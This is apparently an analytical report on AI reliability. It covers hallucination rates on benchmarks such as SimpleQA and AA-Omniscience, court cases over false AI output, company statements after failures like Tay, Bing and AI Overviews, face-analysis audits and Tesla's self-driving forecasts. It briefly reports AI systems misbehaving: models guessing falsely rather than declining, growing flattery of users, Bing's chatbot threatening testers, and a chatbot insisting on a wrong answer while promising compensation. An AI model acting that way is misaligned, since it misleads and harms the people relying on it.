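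OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, illustrates the effect with two of the company's small models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong and declined to answer the remaining 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong and declined 52 per cent. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer it would score −51 per hundred questions, against −4 for the newer one.

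These figures support the argument about incentives but count against one of the paper's conclusions. Kalai and colleagues say that the field can only deal with the problem by changing its main tests, because a few additional tests of hallucination would carry too little weight. Yet OpenAI cut wrong answers by almost two-thirds between these two models while the main tests stayed the same, though accuracy fell by two points. Leaderboards give a company an incentive to reward guessing, but the company decides what to reward. Blaming the whole field's tests is also convenient for a company whose own models make the errors.

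### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean that errors cannot be eliminated, that they cannot be reduced, or that a model cannot learn to decline to answer. Only the first claim has much support, and it needs qualifying.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. That result applies to base models, whose answers can change with post-training. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a chatbot. Avoiding all errors is much harder for a system that answers almost anything. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for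 broad classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

This work does not rule out fewer errors. The theory's minimum error rate for questions about birthdays depends on how many birthdays are rare in the training text, so better training text lowers it. The theory sets no such minimum for mistakes like miscounted letters. OpenAI's article says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size or search tools. But a model can avoid hallucinating on those questions by declining to answer them.

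Models can also learn to decline questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did with half of those in SimpleQA. OpenAI notes that this may be easier for a weaker model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer each one. Declining only the questions it would have answered wrongly is harder.

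Bender and Altman disagreed less than it seemed, because she doubted that errors could disappear and he mainly predicted that they would become much rarer.

### Measured rates

Each test has its own questions and its own way of counting, so the figures below are comparable only within a test.

| Test | Model and date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (OpenAI) | o1, December 2024 | 16% |
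| PersonQA (OpenAI) | o3, April 2025 | 33% |
| PersonQA (OpenAI) | o4-mini, April 2025 | 48% |
| OpenAI's published average | GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 16.8% |
| OpenAI's published average | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 12.7% |
| OpenAI's published average | GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 10.9% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 26–28% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 17% |
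| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 11% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 | 4% |

OpenAI reported the rise in hallucination on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, in the technical document it released with o3 and o4-mini. It noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims as well as more false ones, and said that it needed more research to understand the result. The new models were better than o1 at many other tasks, so the result was a counterexample to the assumption that general progress would reduce hallucination.

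The rate then fell with each GPT-5 model, according to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that quotes Mashable's report of OpenAI's documents. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and outsiders cannot always tell how. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical document for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain its evaluations.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes an outside test that began with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model did not get right. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25 per cent. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had more than three times the rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku. All but three of the models tested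 were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

A model can score well on this measure by hardly answering anything. For example, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's board in September 2026 was 1 per cent, and it belonged to a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025 with a net score of 13. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, so models had improved a great deal in less than a year, and not just by declining more questions.

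The firm then removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leading models still differ sharply in how much they guess. Estimates based on the published scores show that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 of every hundred questions right and about 22 wrong, and leaves about 10 unanswered or only partly answered. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and only about 5 wrong, and leaves about 36 unanswered or partly answered. Fable is the better model if wrong answers do no harm, but Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Kalai and colleagues' complaint about scoring still applied at the end of 2026, because an accuracy table would rank Fable above Carbon despite its having four times as many wrong answers.

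Invented references, the kind of hallucination that first embarrassed lawyers and students, have nearly disappeared from the newest models, according to a Stanford study that Губайловский described in November 2026 in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The researchers took 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025 and repeated the original prompts on twenty models released from mid-2024 onwards. Almost half of the quirks had practically vanished, after about 16 months on average, while three had grown stronger, including the tendency to flatter users. About 60 per cent of the quirks were still noticeable two years after publication.

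The study helps in judging promises to fix defects because it records what happened in similar cases. By its figures, someone who promised in 2023 that a given defect of language models would be gone in two years would have been wrong somewhat more often than right.

Models also still make errors on easy questions. In December 2026 Google DeepMind's new test, Humanity's First Exam, measured how often models get simple questions right every time. Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026) reported that the best model scored 92.4 per cent, which means it got about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once. Developers who tried OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November complained of more hallucinations, among other faults, according to 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such complaints are weaker evidence than a repeated test,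 since people notice and share the failures.

### Which forecasts came true

In Delhi, Altman forecast that hallucinations would be in "a much, much better place" by some point between December 2024 and June 2025, and that people would no longer be talking about them. The first forecast is too vague to judge because he gave no measure. OpenAI reported the rise in hallucinations for o3 and o4-mini within that period, and the improvement in GPT-5 came just after it. In September 2025 a commentator at The Algorithmic Bridge, in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, still saw only "a moderate reduction". By late 2026 Altman's phrase was a fair description. But his second forecast was wrong. OpenAI itself called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models" in September 2025, and its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*,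 still has a section on them.

Suleyman's forecast also failed on any ordinary reading of "largely eliminated", because most leading models were still wrong more often than right on difficult questions in November 2025. Whether it met the 20 per cent definition that Marcus reported depends on the test, so a forecaster who does not name one can choose the result. GPT-5 Thinking passes with OpenAI's average of 16.8 per cent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini fails with 26 per cent on SimpleQA.

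Habib's prediction had not come true by his deadline, which fell in the same month as OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. His reasoning held up better. The later improvement came partly from models declining to answer when they were likely to be wrong, which is roughly the ability he had said developers needed to recover. He had described a plausible mechanism, which was a reason to expect progress but gave people little basis for estimating how long it would take.

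The remaining forecasts of improvement are too vague to score. Crovitz predicted only that models would "begin" to stop hallucinating in 2024, and neither Gates nor Orlick gave a date, though both were right that models would improve. Amodei said there would be "some rate" of error, which has been true so far.

Bender's claim that hallucination "isn't fixable" has held if a fix means no errors at all. If a fix means an error rate low enough for a particular use, such as medical advice, whether she was right depends on a threshold she did not give. Her expectation that the remaining errors would be obscure has been less accurate, because the best models still get some easy questions wrong too.

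### Whether the word misleads

Some critics think the term "hallucination" makes the defect sound less serious, or at least misdescribes it. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) object in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that a person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience, while a language model has no perceptual system. A model that outputs a fictitious citation has produced a statistically likely sequence of words, and calling this a hallucination may hide the cause of the error.

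LaCroix and colleagues use "glosslighting" for the practice of giving a familiar word a narrow technical meaning while still benefiting from the familiar one. Speakers can rely on the human associations of "hallucination" or "reasoning" when these help, and cite the technical definition when someone objects. The researchers do not claim that every speaker does this deliberately. They are more concerned with the foreseeable effects and with the institutions that reward such language.

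The word "hallucination" may also suggest a temporary lapse, since in ordinary speech it means something that interrupts normal perception and usually ends. Applied to a chatbot, it could suggest that the system normally perceives the truth and occasionally loses sight of it. A promise to fix hallucinations would then sound like a promise to return the system to normal. On Bender's account, the model has no such normal state, because it produces true and false statements by the same process. This argument is based only on the word's meaning, and it would take an experiment with readers to show whether they understand it that way.

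The word "hallucination" has not stopped researchers from analysing the defect. Kalai and colleagues note that it differs fundamentally from human hallucination and define it as a plausible falsehood. They compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam, which is also a human comparison but suggests a cause that developers can change. Older alternatives such as "confabulation" also come from psychology. "False statement" would be plainer and would make forecasts easier to check, because readers would ask how many false statements to expect and on what questions.

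### Who pays for false statements

A falling error rate does not determine who should bear the consequences of the remaining errors. Total harm can grow even as the rate falls if more people rely on the systems. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The article is not a strong source, because the 4.2 per cent in its title conflicts with the 11 per cent on Artificial Analysis's own board. Part of the increase in cases may reflect closer checking by courts. Courts usually hold the lawyers who filed the documents responsible, and one court fined two attorneys more than $110,000.

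False statements can also harm people who never used the system. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. For certain searches, the summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the system had mixed up the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. The court held that the summaries were Google's "own statements", unlike ordinary search results, which only point to what others have written.

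Google argued that users could check the results for themselves, but the court rejected this. A reader can hardly check a claim against its source when no source contains it. Google later said that it invests heavily to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". That may well be true, but it is little help to a publisher falsely described as a fraud in the remaining responses.

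The court issued a temporary injunction that bars Google from repeating the false claims, but it did not order the company to pay damages. Google said it would appeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, noted that the decision could extend to every AI answer engine if it is upheld.

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) describes a case in which the Hangzhou Internet Court in China came to a different result. A chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it turned out to be wrong. The student sued for compensation and lost. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service, which meant the provider was liable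 only if it was at fault. The company had warned users about the system's limitations and taken measures against hallucination, and the student had shown no actual harm.

The two cases are too different to compare directly. The student was a user who had seen the warnings and suffered no loss, while the publishers had agreed to nothing and faced damage to their reputations. But under the Hangzhou reasoning, a company can release a system with a known defect as long as it warns people and takes reasonable precautions. A user who does suffer a loss may then have to bear it while the company works on the promised repair.

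In an earlier Canadian case, Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt, who bought full-price tickets to travel to his grandmother's funeral after the airline's chatbot wrongly said he could claim a partial refund later. A spokesperson told Fortune that the chatbot predated generative AI and did not use AI at all, so the case is a precedent on liability for false chatbot output, not on hallucination in a language model.

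Techdirt's Glyn Moody considers the Munich decision a serious problem for the industry because no company can ensure that every AI response is correct. He writes that Google could remove the summaries from its German search pages, but a chatbot company has no service without its generated answers. He also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many uses of AI agents commercially unviable. The injunction, however, only forbids particular false claims about two companies, which Google can block without building a model that never makes mistakes. A ruling that awarded damages for every new falsehood would be much more expensive and would give companies a financial reason to train their models to decline to answer, regardless of what leaderboards reward.

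## Company statements after public AI failures

After an AI system fails publicly, the company that made it sometimes comments within days, and it tends to promise a fix. Google and Microsoft made such promises after five failures between 2015 and 2025, and later tests or announcements show what each company did next.

In June 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, labelled photos of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American on Twitter, and within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. In February 2023 people testing the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine published long conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which had just reached all American users, recommended eating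 rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. A milder failure came in June 2025, when Ask Photos, an AI search tool for people's own pictures, was slower than the search it was meant to replace and found less.

| Failure | Apology | Error called rare | Unusual use blamed | Failure called a lesson | Improvement promised | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Removed the label |
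| Tay, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withdrew the chatbot |
| Bing, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capped the length of chats, then raised the cap |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited some sources and showed no summary for some queries |
| Ask Photos, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Brought back the older search |

### Apologies and excuses

W. Timothy Coombs's Situational Crisis Communication Theory sorts an organisation's public responses to a crisis into three groups, which Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues summarise in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Deny strategies include denying the problem, attacking the accuser and finding a scapegoat. Diminish strategies are excuses and justifications, and rebuild strategies are apologies and compensation. In this theory, the choice of strategy depends on how much responsibility people attribute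 to the organisation.

Google's response in 2015 was close to a pure rebuild strategy. A spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, and a Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, told Alciné on Twitter that the label was "100% not OK". Neither blamed users or called the error rare, but the spokeswoman added that there was "still clearly a lot of work to do with automatic image labelling", which presented the error as partly a sign of a young technology.

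In its first statement on the chatbot Tay, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He accepted responsibility for failing to foresee the abuse but still blamed a coordinated attack.

The later statements contain no apology. Microsoft thanked users who had provoked Bing's chatbot, some in two-hour sessions, for testing its limits. Google described "odd and erroneous overviews" and said it appreciated the feedback. Five cases are too few to show that companies have stopped apologising, and the two earlier apologies both followed racist output, which is harder to excuse than incorrect cooking advice. But Google's Gemini chatbot later produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, possibly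 because of an attempt to correct for bias. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that Google admitted "inaccuracies" in that case without apologising.

In its statement on AI Overviews, Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous answers about depression and smoking in pregnancy. Popchanovska and colleagues say denial protects a company's reputation and delays correction. Saying that a faked screenshot is fake is not harmful in this way, and their definition sensibly excludes companies that dispute particular claims while correcting other errors.

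### Rare errors and unusual users

In its May 2024 statement, *AI Overviews*, Google said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every seven million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, among other things, so the figure is not an error rate. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews performed about as well as "featured snippets", an older search feature, and it published no accuracy rate for either.

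The statement also said that AI Overviews generally did not hallucinate, because Google had built them to show only information backed up by top web results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) tested something close to this by checking 98,020 claims from summaries collected in March and April 2026 against the cited pages, which did not support 11 per cent of them. The design therefore did not work as described two years after the statement. An unsupported claim may still be true, and nobody had published the same measurement for 2024, so the result cannot show whether Google's changes helped.

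Microsoft's first post on Bing, *The new Bing & Edge*, said the trouble occurred in conversations of 15 or more questions. It said that provoking the chatbot took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it". Two days later, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and its next post in the series said that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The trouble started at 15 questions, well below that threshold, so the share of conversations at risk was probably larger.

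Both companies also argued that people had used their products in strange ways. Google noted that "practically no one" had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Hardly any serious pages discuss the question, so the system relied on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. This is a convincing explanation of the error, but people use search engines to ask odd questions, and Google admitted that no testing had matched "having millions of people using the feature with many novel searches".

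A large number of users can make the same error rate look reassuring or alarming. Google said that with billions of queries a day "there are bound to be some oddities and errors". But Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded the company's Ethical AI group and later left, told The New York Times (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023) that among billions of users even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface, and that a single mistake can have "massive social ramifications". Her argument is stronger for an insult that a whole group feels than for a silly recipe, whose harm depends on how many people would follow it.

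### The failure as a lesson

In his post on Tay, Lee argued that developing AI well means trying it out repeatedly with many people, often in public. He promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could anticipate malicious users. Microsoft never brought Tay back as a product, but seven years later it argued for public trials again, writing of Bing's chatbot that "this can't be done solely in the lab" and that the only way to improve it was to have people use it.

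A third post, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, went further, in effect treating the failures as evidence that the trial was working. Microsoft said it would not typically find long, intricate conversations in internal testing, and that finding such "atypical use cases" was "the very reason" for the public preview. When Microsoft (2023) announced the next versions of Bing and Edge in May, it described learning from the preview as "critical to our success".

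This argument has some merit, since nobody can foresee everything that millions of people will type, and Microsoft did restrict the preview to selected testers. But Microsoft had already learned from Tay that strangers would try to make a chatbot misbehave. A general lesson about learning in public can justify any release, including one that repeats an earlier mistake. Microsoft would have been more informative if it had said which tests it had added since Tay and why they had missed the problem.

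### Blocked or repaired

In 2015 Google stopped its system from showing a defect and promised to correct the cause. According to a contemporary report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about AI failures, Google's first fix did not work, so the company stopped applying the label "gorilla" to any photo. Zunger said that Google was also working on "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, but he gave no date for them.

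In one of two checks by reporters, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A spokesperson confirmed that Google was blocking these words and said image labelling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect". This is the circular appeal to a technology's youth that Brown and Michael described, made more than two years after the apology.

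In 2023 The New York Times repeated the test with 44 images, and Google Photos could not find gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. WIRED had found baboons and orangutans in its searches five years earlier, so Google seems to have widened the block while image recognition improved. Google had earlier said the technology was too young, but now it had decided that the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

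The block is defensible. Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported it, at least for a while, because few people need to search for gorillas and the insult is severe. Google may also have fixed much of the defect. Two former employees told The New York Times that the cause was a shortage of Black people in the training photos, and Google said it had since diversified its image collections. Google Lens, a related product, could match a gorilla with pictures of other gorillas but refused to name it. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, guessed that the company could now tell apes from people but feared the consequences of another mistake. Users cannot check this while the block stays in place.

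Other Google products made related errors. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that, in internal tests years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and that the company fixed the problem before release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* recalls that in 2020 a Google image-labelling service identified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. Google told AlgorithmWatch that the work of fighting unfair bias "is never complete". This is probably true, but it sets no deadline that Google could be held to.

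Microsoft also began with a restriction, limiting Bing users on 17 February 2023 to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60 and said it intended to bring back longer chats. It also added settings for the chatbot's tone, from "Precise" to "Creative". By 27 March people could have 20 exchanges per conversation and 200 a day, according to *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023). Microsoft thus largely kept its promise of longer chats. The new limit was above the 15 questions at which it had first reported trouble, which suggests that the company had come to trust the chatbot more. But Microsoft did not publish a rate of bad conversations before or after the changes, so outsiders could not tell how much of the increase came from fixing the chatbot and how much from accepting the remaining risk.

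Google addressed the causes of the rock and glue answers in AI Overviews by reducing its use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for nonsensical questions and for some other queries where they had not been helpful. Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, but its statement describes only some of them, gives no target for any, and ends with a promise to "keep improving". In July 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children after running more than 2,600 searches from child accounts. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the problems the nonprofit found included inaccurate information, and that Google rejected the findings.

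Only the Ask Photos promise had a date. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* reports that on 3 June 2025 a Google manager wrote that the tool "isn't where it needs to be" and that Google had paused its release. He promised a better version in about two weeks, one that would match the original search's speed and ability to find pictures. Users remembered the original, so they could easily check this. Google resumed the release later that month, having kept the promise partly by bringing back the original search. Google said "classic search" would now deliver quick results for simple queries while its AI models worked on harder ones. Complaints continued, and in March 2026 Google announced a simple switch for returning entirely to the old search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

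### Face analysis: a repair that outsiders measured

Commercial face analysis had a defect similar to the one in Google Photos, but researchers measured it before and after the companies responded. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the first measurements in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female.

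Existing test collections were mostly photos of lighter-skinned faces, so an average score could hide failures on darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection with photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each face by sex and by skin type on a dermatological scale, then calculated the error rate for each combination.

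Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

| Company and year of test | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft, 2018 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
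| Face++, 2017 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Face++, 2018 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| IBM, 2018 | 17.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Kairos, 2018 | 22.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

The companies had replied very differently to the first results, and in this small sample their replies were a poor guide to how much their systems improved. Microsoft said that it took fairness seriously and had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Megvii did not reply, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most, by 30 percentage points. IBM gave the most specific answer, announcing a new version and reporting an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own set of similar portraits. In the second test, its error rate for that group was 17 per cent, nearly five times the figure it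 had reported.

General progress in the field cannot easily explain the improvement. Amazon and Kairos had access to the same published research and news coverage, but in 2018 their programs performed about as badly on darker-skinned women as those of the companies audited in 2017 had a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that naming companies in public had pushed them to act. However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products may also have been improving. The companies audited in 2017 also knew what kind of photographs to expect the second time, so their gains on formal portraits may overstate their gains on everyday pictures. Amazon disputed its result, saying the researchers had used an outdated version of its program and had confused face analysis with identifying individuals.

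Google could delete a word that few customers searched for, but Microsoft, IBM and Megvii were selling the classification itself, so they could not block the error without withdrawing the feature. They also had a published error rate to improve on. A lower error rate did not resolve whether a program should guess people's sex from their faces, and in 2022 Microsoft decided to retire that feature too.

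### How typical these statements are

Famous failures are a biased sample, and incident databases can partly correct for this. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors had marked 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as containing a response. The researchers read these reports and found that only five were official, voluntary statements from the developer or the organisation using the system. The five included Microsoft's post on Tay and a statement from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre.

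Companies rarely published an explanation after an AI failure. More often, a spokesperson answered a journalist's question, and many of these answers blamed someone else. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adjust it. Richards and colleagues found that the official statements expressed an intention to learn but did not say what the company had learnt or would do differently. Google's list of changes to AI Overviews was more informative, so well-known statements like it may give too favourable an impression of the rest.

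The researchers warn that their sample depends on what English-language media report and what volunteers submit. They also found tentative signs that the victim's status affects how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended the public, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation.

Popchanovska and colleagues studied a larger set of 9,705 entries from three databases. A language model read one news article per entry and listed the actions reported after the incident, whoever took them. It found no actions in 2,803 entries. It then sorted the rest into 32 types of response, giving each entry up to five labels.

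Depending on the database, 30 to 43 per cent of the classified entries reported an investigation, and 34 to 45 per cent reported action by courts, police or regulators. Between a fifth and a quarter reported a restriction on the system or its use, such as switching off a feature. Denial or avoidance appeared in 3.3 to 4.4 per cent of entries and made up about 1 per cent of all labels. The researchers think these figures are too low, because a company that stays silent seldom prompts an article.

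These figures cannot show how often companies deny, diminish or rebuild, because the study has a category for denial but none for excuses or apologies, and it groups compensation with other financial measures. Google's remark that practically no one asked about eating rocks would not be counted as a diminish strategy. A promise of repair also does not clearly fit any of the three strategies as the study describes them. Companies can make such a promise alongside an apology, as happened in 2015, or instead of one.

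The study also counts promises as actions. In one example, the model's list of responses by YouTube includes a statement that the company acts quickly when it discovers inappropriate content. After the death of a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, the company said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers and easier access to emergency services. The researchers mark these measures "announced only" in their case study but do not make this distinction in their main statistics. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger, the airline at first told him it would update the chatbot but did not give him the refund.

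The method has other limits. Another language model checked a sample of 375 extracted statements and judged 87 per cent faithful to the article. Most of the faulty ones had lost a qualification or the speaker's name, a serious problem when the aim is to separate what a company did from what it said it would do. Two people independently labelled 300 entries and chose identical sets of labels for only 27 per cent. The classifying model agreed with each person more closely than they agreed with each other, but the people and the model had only the names of the categories, not their definitions.

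Popchanovska and colleagues make a promise of their own in the paper's abstract, where they expect their method "to become better and more reliable over time as language models improve". They give a mechanism, since anyone can run the same instructions on a newer model, but no date or target. A newer model might well preserve more of the qualifications, but it could not determine from a single article, published soon after a failure, whether the company later kept its word.

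## Driverless cars

Most driving is routine, and by the mid-2010s computers could do much of it. They had more trouble with unusual situations, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each kind is rare, but there are so many that every car eventually encounters one. Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, sold a self-driving feature before it existed, and Musk kept giving dates for its arrival. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, ran cars without drivers in a few places and published how often they crashed.

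Rare failures matter because human drivers seldom crash. *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that people driving on ordinary streets in four American urban areas have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 250,000 miles. Musk said in 2017 that nobody should be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. If trips average ten miles, such a car would crash every 10,000 miles, about 25 times as often as people do. A developer can therefore show thousands of miles without trouble and still be far from the goal, which makes the first-step fallacy especially tempting.

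Engineers grade automation by level. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city or dry weather, and a Level 5 car would do it anywhere. Tesla sold cars with a Level 2 system that owners could use on almost any road, and expected software updates to make the cars autonomous. Waymo started with Level 4 cars in small areas.

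### Musk's forecasts

Musk has forecast self-driving Teslas since at least 2013. The table lists ten of his forecasts and what Tesla had on the road when each was due. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself.

| Forecast made | What Musk forecast | On the road at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Cars able to do 90 per cent of a driver's miles in 2015 | Autopilot, a Level 2 system for highways, released in October 2015 |
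| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Autopilot, with the driver supervising |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without touching the controls | Autopilot; the drive had not happened |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxis; a few owners testing "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than people in 2021 | The beta, for selected owners, who had to supervise it |
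| August 2022 | Wide release of self-driving in the US by the end of 2022 | The beta, open to all North American buyers of the option, who had to supervise it |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 driving "later this year" | The beta, with the driver supervising |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a Tesla employee in the car |
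| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | The same two areas |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the US by the end of 2026 | By early December, robotaxis without a supervisor in eight urban areas of Texas and Florida |

In 2015 Musk said full autonomy was two or three years away. By late 2018 he said it was one year away, and from 2019 he usually expected it within the same year. In July 2023 he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

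He was better at predicting specific events a few weeks or months ahead. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself from the factory to a buyer's home, as he had forecast that month. Tesla also started making the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in April 2026 as planned, though production began slowly. Tesla could do both without a car that handles every rare situation on the road, so these successes are weak evidence for his larger forecasts.

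Musk often added that regulators might cause delays. In 2016 he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" and expected regulators to need at least another year. But in early 2021, around the time he told investors that he was "highly confident" about that year, news emerged that Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Full Self-Driving could not drive autonomously. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict this difference between what a company tells investors and what its engineers tell an official.

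### Selling a product before it is finished

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and it began selling the future software as an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability". The name described what the car might one day do. From May 2021, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That sentence literally describes what the designers intended, but a shopper could easily take it to mean what the car could already do.

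Tesla added the label "Beta" to its Full Self-Driving software in October 2020. Software companies use the label for a nearly finished version that they give to outsiders to find the remaining faults. It made a sudden stop or a wrong turn look like the kind of fault that testing is supposed to find, so these errors raised less doubt about whether the approach could work. Microsoft made a similar argument about Bing's chatbot, but Tesla's testers drove among pedestrians and other motorists who had not volunteered. The beta lasted more than three years, although the label implies that a product is nearly finished.

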